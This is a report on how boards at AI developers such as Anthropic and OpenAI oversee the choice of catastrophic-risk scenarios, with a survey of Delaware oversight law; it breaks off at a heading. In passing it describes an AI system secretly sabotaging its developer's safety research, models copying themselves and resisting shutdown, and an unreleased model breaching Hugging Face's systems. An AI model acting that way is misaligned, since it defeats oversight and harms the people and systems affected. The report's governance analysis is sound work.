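# Board oversight of catastrophic-risk scenarios at AI developers

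## What catastrophic-risk scenarios are and why their selection matters

A catastrophic-risk scenario describes a chain of events in which an AI system contributes to harm on a very large scale, in enough detail to test a model, a safeguard or the company itself against it. Examples include a terrorist making a known pathogen with a chatbot's help, and an AI system quietly altering the results of its developer's own safety research. Developers use scenarios to decide which experiments to run before releasing a model, which protections to build, and what to tell governments and the public about the remaining danger. Board oversight refers to the directors' role in this work, which may be to approve the choice of scenarios, question it, or simply hear about it afterwards.

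"Catastrophic" has no single agreed meaning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and notes that some laws define it differently. A published policy that says which catastrophic risks a developer assesses and what it does about them is generally called a safety framework.

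The term "stress test" is used here in the sense borrowed from finance, where banks and their regulators estimate what a bank would lose in a scenario such as a deep recession. AI developers more often speak of threat models, evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and risk reports, in which they assemble the evidence and state how dangerous they think their models are.

### Threat model, scenario and test

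A test result depends on earlier choices at three levels. The broadest is the threat model, a general account of how AI could cause a kind of harm. The second is the scenario, and one threat model yields many scenarios that differ in attacker, route and outcome. The third is the test, which nearly always substitutes for something that nobody could safely or legally try.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows all of these choices. The company used four threat models: sabotage by an AI system inside an organisation that relies on it, very rapid automated research, known chemical or biological weapons in the hands of people with few resources, and new weapons in the hands of better-funded teams. Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its main analysis for the time being, reasoning that knowledge speeds up work on a biological weapon much more than work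 on a nuclear one, where the hard part is getting the material.

For known weapons, Anthropic described eight scenarios, one of them redacted. They differ in how the attacker gets sustained help, such as by misusing a trusted customer's access or stealing the model. The scenarios rest on assumptions that could be wrong. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need guidance over weeks or months, so it worries most about attacks that keep working for that long, but it has no confident view on whether a single session might be enough.

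The tests are further still from the event. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others had a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, against 25% for the internet group, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the threshold for its stronger safeguards. Although the result was below that and every participant made critical errors, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them. That seems right, because a two-day written plan is a poor substitute for months of practical work by a person whose skills nobody knows, and experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge such work takes.

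*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a more general gap across the industry. Capability tests show what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who might use it, in what setting and against what defences, none of which a virology quiz measures.

### One safeguard, two attackers

Suppose a developer builds a classifier, a program that reads users' questions and the model's answers and blocks exchanges that would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer tests it against a lone person with an undergraduate science degree. This person does not know how to make the weapon, so they have to keep asking the model about something known to be dangerous. The classifier catches these questions and passes the test.

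In a second scenario, a team with a few million dollars and several recent PhDs replaces the lone novice. The team already knows the textbook steps and wants the model's help with hard research problems. A hard problem in toxicology can look much the same whether the goal is a painkiller or a poison, so the classifier lets most of the requests through and the safeguard fails. Nobody altered the program between the two tests. The first pass was genuine, but it gave no information about how the safeguard would perform against a team.

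In its policy, Anthropic describes attackers with basic technical backgrounds and a programme with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities. It recommends similar protections against both, but to a higher standard for the programme.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two real cases close to the team's, in which researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude for computational work on venoms and toxins. The classifier barely hindered them because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were specialists working on new compounds. The researchers described largely therapeutic aims, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, so these cases should not be read as successful attacks. In another case, the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to make a virus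 more transmissible, which was the kind of request Anthropic had designed it to block. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in such highly technical work, and that the safe course is to offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has reason to trust. Testing against the second attacker may therefore lead a company to a different kind of safeguard, whereas testing against the first would only have led it to refine the classifier.

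The type of attacker that developers should test for also changes as models improve. MCNAIR's 2026 review of the chemical and biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model can replace experts or speed them up. A company that kept running only the novice tests would be rechecking what it had already concluded.

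### What a scenario set leaves out

A scenario set consists of the scenarios chosen for one round of testing together with those left out. Omissions are harder to notice than failures because they produce no bad test result.

In February 2026 Anthropic's variants included an attacker who exploits a trusted customer's exemption from the filters, but not the company's own contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, in August. For eleven months, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside workers chat with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off logging.

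Anthropic searched the old transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, it revised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and said that other unknown gaps of this kind now seemed more likely. It wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The list of ways harm could occur had been too short, although no test result had turned out to be false.

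An assessment can also cover a risk but omit one of the ways it could arise. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research in February as very low because its best model was far from able to do its researchers' whole job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that research could speed up substantially before full automation, and that this could also add to the threat.

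The wording of a threshold can determine whether a model meets it. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the company says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but it is a decision about what counts as the danger, which cannot be settled by laboratory measurement.

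### Severity, plausibility and the tail

No company can test every scenario, so people rank them, mostly by severity, which is how much harm a scenario would do, and plausibility, which is how credible it is that the scenario could happen. Plausibility is weaker than probability, because a person can find a chain of events credible without knowing whether the odds are one in a hundred or one in a million. When people can put numbers on both the probability and the size of each harm, they can calculate the expected harm by multiplying the two and adding up the results. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this sort and at other times reasons informally.

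A tail event, named for the thin end of a probability curve, is one that people judge very unlikely but extremely harmful. Anthropic treats new biological weapons roughly this way. A well-resourced group would have to try to make one, succeed, and then release it, on purpose or by accident. The company considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It keeps the threat on its list because the damage could exceed that of any past pandemic.

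Modest disagreements about each step in such a chain can produce a large disagreement about the whole. In a hypothetical case, one sensible expert gives each of the three steps a one in ten chance once the step before it has happened, so the whole chain has a chance of one in a thousand. Another gives each step a three in ten chance, which makes the whole chain's chance 27 in a thousand. Their estimates of the expected harm would then differ by a factor of 27, and there is no record of past cases to show which estimate is closer.

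Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a company has decided it will accept. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers state it as probability times severity over a period of time. Where severity can't be quantified, they suggest a cap on the probability of a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Older industries have figures like this. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger a protection. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer with no stated tolerance still implies one through its choice of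 protections, though outsiders can hardly tell what it is.

In a stress test, people take a scenario as given and work out what would happen to a system or a company. In a reverse stress test, they start from an outcome they could not accept and work back to the events that might produce it. Campos and colleagues describe how engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long reasoned in both directions. Event trees branch forward from an initial failure to its consequences, and fault trees run back from a disaster to its possible causes. Working backward is particularly useful for catching omissions. Someone who began from "people we have not vetted are using our model without its filters" would have had to list everyone with unfiltered access, and contractors would probably have come up, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

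### Directors, managers and judgement

A company's board of directors oversees how it is run. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest commitments, and answers for the company as a whole. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company day to day. Some people belong to both groups, often including the chief executive. The difference matters because most directors are part-time, meet a limited number of times a year, and depend on management for much of their information, including information about management itself.

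Many boards delegate closer work to committees. A risk committee is a group of directors who oversee risk on the board's behalf. Its members have more time for the subject than the full board does, and can question the staff who did the analysis. Campos and colleagues place board oversight between a risk owner, who is responsible for managing a particular risk, and an audit function that is independent enough to challenge decisions. In their scheme, directors oversee how senior managers make decisions about risk, but don't make those decisions for them.

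Directors bring business judgement to choosing scenarios, meaning practical judgement about strategy, incentives, trade-offs and the company as a whole. This is different from the business judgment rule, a legal presumption, strongest in the American state of Delaware, that protects directors' informed and good-faith decisions from second-guessing by courts. A board can choose scenarios badly and still have the rule's protection, so the protection is not evidence that the directors chose well or have expertise in subjects such as pathogens.

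This leaves three questions about an AI developer's board, the first of which is what directors should approve. They could approve every scenario, only the threat models and the risk tolerance, or nothing, as when executives approve a risk report and the board receives it afterwards. Directors who must approve hundreds of technical details will probably do so without reading them, but if they approve only broad principles, they may never see the choice between the novice and the expert team.

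Directors understand the models far less well than the people whose work they oversee, but they may help by noticing how incentives affect the choice of scenarios. A team that has built a safeguard, for example, has some reason to imagine attackers that the safeguard can stop. Directors have incentives too, and not every board will want to hear about a scenario that would delay a profitable release.

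Directors have to decide whether the list of scenarios in front of them is good enough, even though nobody knows how likely each scenario is. A director who asks for the probability of an engineered pandemic will get either a number with little evidence behind it or an honest refusal to give one.

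## Who chooses the scenarios at the main developers today

At the AI developers that have published their procedures, employees write the scenarios and executives approve the analysis based on them. Directors mostly hear about it afterwards. They have more influence over the general policy, which sets the kinds of harm that staff must examine. At Anthropic, directors vote on changes to that policy. None of the policies described below gives a board a vote on individual scenarios.

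A director who receives a finished risk report can still ask why a scenario is missing, but by then the staff have run their experiments and the company may have released the model.

### Anthropic: staff draft and executives approve

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. They must state their criteria for choosing which threat models to assess, and describe those threat models, the test results and the protections in place.

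The policy lists four threat models that every report must cover, the same four that Anthropic used in its February report, and staff can add others. Staff are fairly free to choose the scenarios within each threat model, because the policy doesn't specify how many are needed or require staff to record the ones they considered and rejected. Having to state their criteria would not by itself have led the drafters to think of the outside contractors they missed in February.

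Anthropic then asks its employees to criticize the draft, especially any weak methods or gaps in the analysis, and usually asks trusted outsiders for criticism too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, receive the decision, the report and the internal comments only after the two have decided.

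The comments may be the most useful part of that bundle. A director who isn't a biologist is unlikely to notice a missing route to a weapon, but can read that a staff biologist thought one was missing and ask what happened to the objection. This works only if staff write their objections down. Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so a fair number of people could object. It also gives the board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible policy breaches, but a badly chosen scenario may not breach the policy.

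Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information, though the Trust can ask for a review at any time. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the directors and have 30 days to comment, so the directors may well read it without the reviewers' comments. Anthropic is trying to move towards finishing the external review first, and may later make that a requirement.

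### When Anthropic's board has to approve the report

The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that one company's systems add to what other companies' systems already pose. Suppose a rival sells a model that gives poisoners a good deal of help, and Anthropic's new model would give them about the same. The absolute risk might be high, but withholding Anthropic's model would hardly reduce it.

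There are good reasons for someone other than the executives to judge this argument. It depends on judgements about competitors and about the company's purpose, and any company racing its competitors has an incentive to find it convincing. But the policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major role". The executives who prepare the decision would probably do so, and they would then be judging whether they need the board's permission.

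The condition also depends on the type of argument, not the size of the danger. If executives judged a risk to be high but thought the benefits justified it, without comparing Anthropic's models with anyone else's, they could approve the report by themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes board approval as necessary when a decision is partly based on marginal risk. The wording in version 3.4 is narrower. Anthropic must publish extra analysis if marginal risk is part of the case for going ahead despite high risk across the industry, but the directors vote only if it is a major part.

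### What Anthropic's directors control through the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Because the policy contains the minimum list of threat models and the capability thresholds, the directors also vote on changes to those. This vote is probably their greatest formal influence over the scenarios.

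Anthropic introduced the "functionally substitute" threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons through such a change in May 2026. Such a board vote can affect hundreds of later tests because it determines which abilities staff look for. Anthropic's change log explains only that the revision better tracks the threat model of concern, so an outsider can't tell whether the directors debated it at length or approved it quickly.

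Anthropic's original approach was for the board to approve evaluations in advance. The company abandoned this in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. It also worried that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks. These are good reasons to keep a board out of decisions about individual tests, but they apply less well to scenarios. A virology test may be out of date in months, whereas the choice between preparing for a lone novice and preparing for a funded team is likely to last longer.

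Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. The company only consults the board on that choice, so the Trust has more say than the directors over who checks the scenarios from outside. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes the company's share-sale documents, the Trust can also remove the directors it elects but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. If the Trust objected to the scenarios, it would have to persuade the board or change its members.

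Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, reporting on the share-sale filing of October 2026, names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's background should make him better informed about biological scenarios than most directors, though he also runs a large company. Version 3.4 of the policy, which predates the filing by a few months, assigns duties to the board as a whole and no separate task to the committee, so it doesn't specify whether these two directors examine the threat models before their colleagues do.

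### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published more explicit rules for choosing between risks. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which the company measures for each major release and for which it prepares safeguards, only if the associated risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
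- **Measurable:** the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** the same people could not have caused the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

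Measurability is an odd criterion because it depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. A plausible and enormous risk could fail it because nobody has devised a good test. OpenAI can put such a risk in a "Research Category", where staff develop threat models and tests but the company does not set the same formal thresholds. This is partly reasonable, since a company can't enforce a threshold it can't measure. But the disasters that are easiest to test for will tend to get the most attention.

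OpenAI used the criteria to rearrange its list in April 2025. It kept biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks as Tracked Categories, and added AI self-improvement, which had been part of a broader category called "model autonomy". It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. Like Anthropic, it cited the difficulty of getting the material, and it added that nobody can fully study the subject without access to classified information. The second reason concerns OpenAI's ability to investigate the risk, not how severe the event would be.

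OpenAI also moved the rest of model autonomy to the research list, including a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and its ability to copy itself and resist being shut down. OpenAI thought the threat models for these were not yet mature enough. Such scenarios have looked more pressing since July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

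OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that it did not fit the criteria, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. In the same revision, the company gave lower priority to safety drills, preferring to have people attack its safeguards continuously. Such attacks are a good way to find weaknesses in a safeguard, but a drill can also show whether the right people would respond, which is part of the purpose of a company stress test.

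### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of managers from different parts of the company, reviews and approves the threat model for each Tracked Category. OpenAI is unusually clear about who approves its threat models.

Staff make the more specific choices later, before OpenAI releases a model that needs safeguards. They identify the plausible ways that particular release could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. The resulting Safeguards Report is the closest thing in OpenAI's published process to a scenario set, and the Safety Advisory Group uses it to judge whether the protections are sufficient. The report must mention notable limitations in its information, but OpenAI does not specifically require it to list the routes to harm that staff left out.

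The chief executive, or a person whom the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The same person makes the final decision on releasing a model and accepts any remaining risk. Someone who may want to release the model therefore chooses the people who approve the threat models. Those members may be knowledgeable and stubborn, and a chief executive who ignored them would have to explain why, but the framework allows the leadership to act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

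OpenAI's directors are involved through the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports from the executives. The board can reverse a decision if necessary. On paper, these powers are stronger than being told about a decision, as Anthropic's directors usually are. However, OpenAI's directors have to choose to use them, because the framework doesn't require threat models to go to the committee for approval.

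The framework also doesn't require a board vote on changes to itself. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and, under the usual procedure, the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under the current rules, OpenAI's executives could drop cyberattacks from the tracked list without a board vote, while Anthropic's executives would need board approval to remove a threat model from their minimum list.

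It has also become less clear which employees do the preparatory work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July 2026 the team that assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the work did move to several groups, a director would have to question more people about a gap between two threat models, and perhaps none of them would feel responsible for it.

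### The California memorandum

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets its powers from both the company's own policy and a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed in October 2025 with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In return, Bonta did not oppose OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The memorandum keeps the committee on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require extra protections and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

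The agreement also keeps the committee somewhat separate from the business. The committee's chair at the time, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the foundation's board. He did not sit on the company's board but could attend its meetings as an observer.

A committee could use these powers over safeguards and releases to get a scenario onto the list. If its members thought that staff had ignored a well-funded attacker, for example, they could hold back a model until someone had tested the safeguards against one. But they would first have to know that staff had left the attacker out, and they would learn that only if executives showed them or they asked the right question.

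ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Bonta alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These allegations concern the company's conduct in general rather than its choice of scenarios in particular.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI has two overlapping documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The second, published in May 2026, is OpenAI's public account of how it meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

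The two documents define the danger differently. The newer one covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A cyberattack on a hospital system that killed 200 people would clearly meet this definition, but it would not meet the Preparedness Framework's, which requires either thousands of deaths or huge economic losses, unless the economic losses were large enough. A director who asks whether OpenAI has covered such an attack needs to know which document the answer refers to.

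The newer list has four categories: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation of public opinion is back a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the other list. Legal requirements seem to be the main reason, since the company still thinks monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing beforehand. It has no settled risk tiers for manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control are provisional. Nuclear weapons are also back, although OpenAI says it is still developing threat models for them.

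A second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks for European purposes. This subsidiary provides the company's models in the EU. Seven kinds of people or bodies can propose a change to the document, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the Irish directors and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". OpenAI does not say whether either group can refuse a change under this procedure, though the committee can still use its wider powers.

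### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels the framework describes. Most of the text dated from 2023, when those levels were still hypothetical.

No new version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, still used the existing framework to classify the company's newest model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, said OpenAI was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about how risky a system is. The company wants safety cases before it continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful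 behaviour. Staff would then have to choose scenarios earlier, because they would need to decide what could go wrong during training as well as after release.

The most recent description of the directors' role is vague. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. It adds that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the committee sees every difficult case or very few.

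OpenAI has given outsiders more access. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro. Transluce's work is the most relevant to the choice of scenarios, because it will examine OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training and look for gaps and possible improvements. An outside report on what the tests omit would be valuable to the board committee if it arrives in time for the committee to act on it.

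### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts with the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and staff then work out the minimum abilities a model would need for each. The February 2025 version named internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response when a model came close to having these abilities. The September 2025 version refers more generally to an "appropriate governance function" that must accept the safety case before a general release. These are management bodies, while the directors with ultimate responsibility sit on the board of the parent company, Alphabet, and are far removed from choosing individual scenarios.

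Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 comes closest to a reverse stress test. Meta started with catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and worked back to the chains of events that could produce them. Internal and outside experts helped build these threat scenarios, while a leadership team decided whether to release the model. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when it wrote its own five criteria. Meta's method is good for finding several routes to the same disaster, but it can't identify a disaster that nobody listed at the start.

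Under Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, executive officers or their delegates decide whether a model with dangerous abilities is safe enough to deploy. The framework falls under Microsoft's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit and board oversight. This gives the directors a general responsibility, which is much narrower than a duty to approve a list of scenarios.

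xAI, the developer of the Grok models, relied heavily on numerical scores in standard tests in its August 2025 framework, and planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular risks. A named owner gives directors someone to question. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, so the board with final responsibility is now that of a company which also has rockets and satellites to worry about.

### A comparison of twelve frameworks

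In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which grades the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process, which includes the board's work.

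The overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in use among the twelve. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a systematic way to identify unknown risks. Without one, a company will mostly choose to test for disasters it has already thought of.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a board that questions its executives closely every month could earn no credit if the framework doesn't mention it, and a company could earn credit for a committee that hardly meets. Since the scoring, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, in February 2026, and later disclosed its safety and risk committee. OpenAI has added the Frontier Governance Framework, which gives the Irish board a role. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to how these two companies would rank on board oversight now.

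### Who proposes, approves and hears about each choice

The table shows who is responsible for each step at Anthropic and OpenAI, from the general policy down to the individual scenario. "Undisclosed" means the company's published framework names nobody for that step.

| Choice | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** the policy, including the minimum threat models and the thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Trust | The public, by the date the change takes effect |
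| **Anthropic:** a risk report, including any extra threat models | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and Trust after approval; staff; the public, with redactions |
| **Anthropic:** individual scenarios | Internal experts, as part of the report | No separate approval; they go through with the report | The same people, as far as the report describes the scenarios |
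| **OpenAI:** the Preparedness Framework and its Tracked Categories | Undisclosed; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and makes a recommendation | Chief executive or delegate | The board committee can ask for information; any routine notice to it is undisclosed |
| **OpenAI:** the threat model for a Tracked Category | Staff, with information from outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | The board committee can ask for information; any routine notice to it is undisclosed |
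| **OpenAI:** the routes to harm considered for a release | Staff; the team is undisclosed | Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards; chief executive or delegate decides on the release | The board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| **OpenAI:** the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, executives and certain senior staff | Undisclosed; the legal department runs the process | The board committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland, for important changes; the public within 30 days |

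## What the law asks of directors

Neither Delaware company law nor the new AI laws of California, New York and the European Union require directors to approve catastrophic-risk scenarios. Delaware law comes closest to requiring directors to ask about them, but only indirectly, through lawsuits that shareholders bring after something has gone wrong. The AI laws apply earlier, by requiring developers to set out how they assess catastrophic risk, but they let each company decide most of its board's role.

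The state where a company is incorporated sets the rules on its directors' duties. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules apply to their directors. Some other developers are incorporated elsewhere, such as Microsoft in Washington and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in Texas.

### Decisions and failures to decide

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors who made a decision informed themselves first, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who challenges the decision has to produce evidence against one of these presumptions, such as a director's personal stake in the outcome. Without such evidence, the court will uphold the decision if it had any rational purpose, even if it turned out very badly. One reason for this deference is that judges review the decision with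 hindsight the directors didn't have.

Suppose a board reads a summary of two scenarios, one in which a novice misuses the company's model and one in which an expert team does. The board hears from staff who disagree about the scenarios, then decides to spend most of the testing budget on the novice scenario. An expert team later uses the model to make a poison. The business judgment rule would almost certainly protect these directors, even though they prioritized the wrong scenario.

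The rule protects only decisions, including a deliberate decision to do nothing. Directors who never considered a subject have exercised no judgement for the court to respect. Delaware's oversight duty, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, covers such failures. Caremark was a health-care company that had paid about $250 million for making illegal payments to doctors, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In approving a settlement, the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about such problems reaches them.

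Directors can breach the duty by setting up no reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring the information it produces. Shareholders rarely win these cases. According to an article on Mondaq, the court required "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight". The law firm Goodwin (2019) explains that shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored clear warnings.

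The bad-faith requirement makes cases hard to win, but it is also why directors take them seriously. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but it doesn't let them excuse bad faith.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

Two cases show what judges expect when a risk is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak. According to Mondaq, three customers died, and the company recalled everything it sold and closed its factories for months. The shareholder alleged that inspections had found increasingly serious problems before the outbreak, yet there was no record that the board had ever discussed them.

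The Delaware Supreme Court found that Blue Bell's board needed its own system for monitoring food safety because the subject was "essential and mission critical". The directors had pointed out that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations, but the court found neither sufficient. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's finding that nominal compliance "does not imply that the board implemented a system to monitor food safety". The managers' reports were not enough because, as JD Supra explains, the managers decided whether to include food safety.

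The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed most of the shareholders' claims to go ahead. She found both kinds of failure in the allegations, according to The D&O Diary (2021). The shareholders alleged that the board had no way of overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash and ignored safety warnings between the two crashes. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

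Zurn also found it reasonable to infer that helpful evidence missing from Boeing's files "does not exist" (Weil, 2021). A board that discussed safety thoroughly but kept no record might therefore struggle to get a case dismissed.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume that the shareholders' factual claims are true, so neither court decided after a trial that the directors had acted in bad faith. The standard is quite low. The judges in *Marchand* described the duty as making a good faith effort, "i.e., try". Jones Day (2019) thought the ruling reinforced the existing duty without greatly changing it.

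### How far the duty reaches into the choice of scenarios

An AI developer's directors would struggle to argue that catastrophic risk is a side issue, because their own company publishes documents explaining how its product might help kill thousands of people. JD Supra's article on *Marchand* suggests that courts will expect more from boards of companies whose products could affect public health or safety, and the most capable AI models seem to fit that description.

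Delaware judges have been most willing to apply the oversight duty where a company broke the law or neglected safety rules, and much less willing where it misjudged a business risk. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had missed signs of the coming collapse in subprime mortgages, because the business judgment rule protected their assessment of that sort of risk. A developer that leaves a well-funded attacker off its list of risk scenarios may have broken no law, in which case its directors could plausibly argue that they are more like Citigroup's than Blue Bell's.

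If directors were sued over a catastrophic scenario that the company had failed to consider, the outcome would probably depend on whether they had asked which scenarios staff had considered. A board that never asked would be the most exposed to liability, particularly if it received no regular information about catastrophic risk. The business judgment rule would normally protect a board that asked, read the answer and wrongly accepted the list of scenarios as complete, because it would have made a decision.

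Most boards probably fall between these two. They receive a finished risk report that describes the chosen scenarios and omits the rejected ones. This is a little like Blue Bell, because managers decide what the directors hear about the gaps. But a detailed report every few months is still a reporting system, and the duty only requires directors to try. A court would probably not find bad faith merely because the system was mediocre.

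Anthropic's directors are in a stronger position on this point than a board that has to ask for information, because they receive the staff's comments with each risk report. But if a staff biologist writes that the report has missed a route to a weapon, and the directors read this and do nothing, a shareholder could later call the comment an ignored warning, much as shareholders in Japan did with tsunami forecasts after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Showing directors fewer comments, as a cautious lawyer might suggest, would be a mistake, since avoiding information about a central risk is close to what got Blue Bell's board into trouble. Directors are better protected by a record of what they asked about the objection, what answer they got and why they accepted that answer.

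In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty to oversee the areas they are responsible for. This matters at AI developers because executives usually approve the risk analysis before the board sees it.

These lawsuits are still a weak way to improve scenarios. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people its AI system harmed. Such suits also tend to follow what Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) calls a "corporate trauma". A board can neglect tail events for years without suffering one, and a settlement won't undo a tail event that does happen.

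### What public benefit corporation status changes

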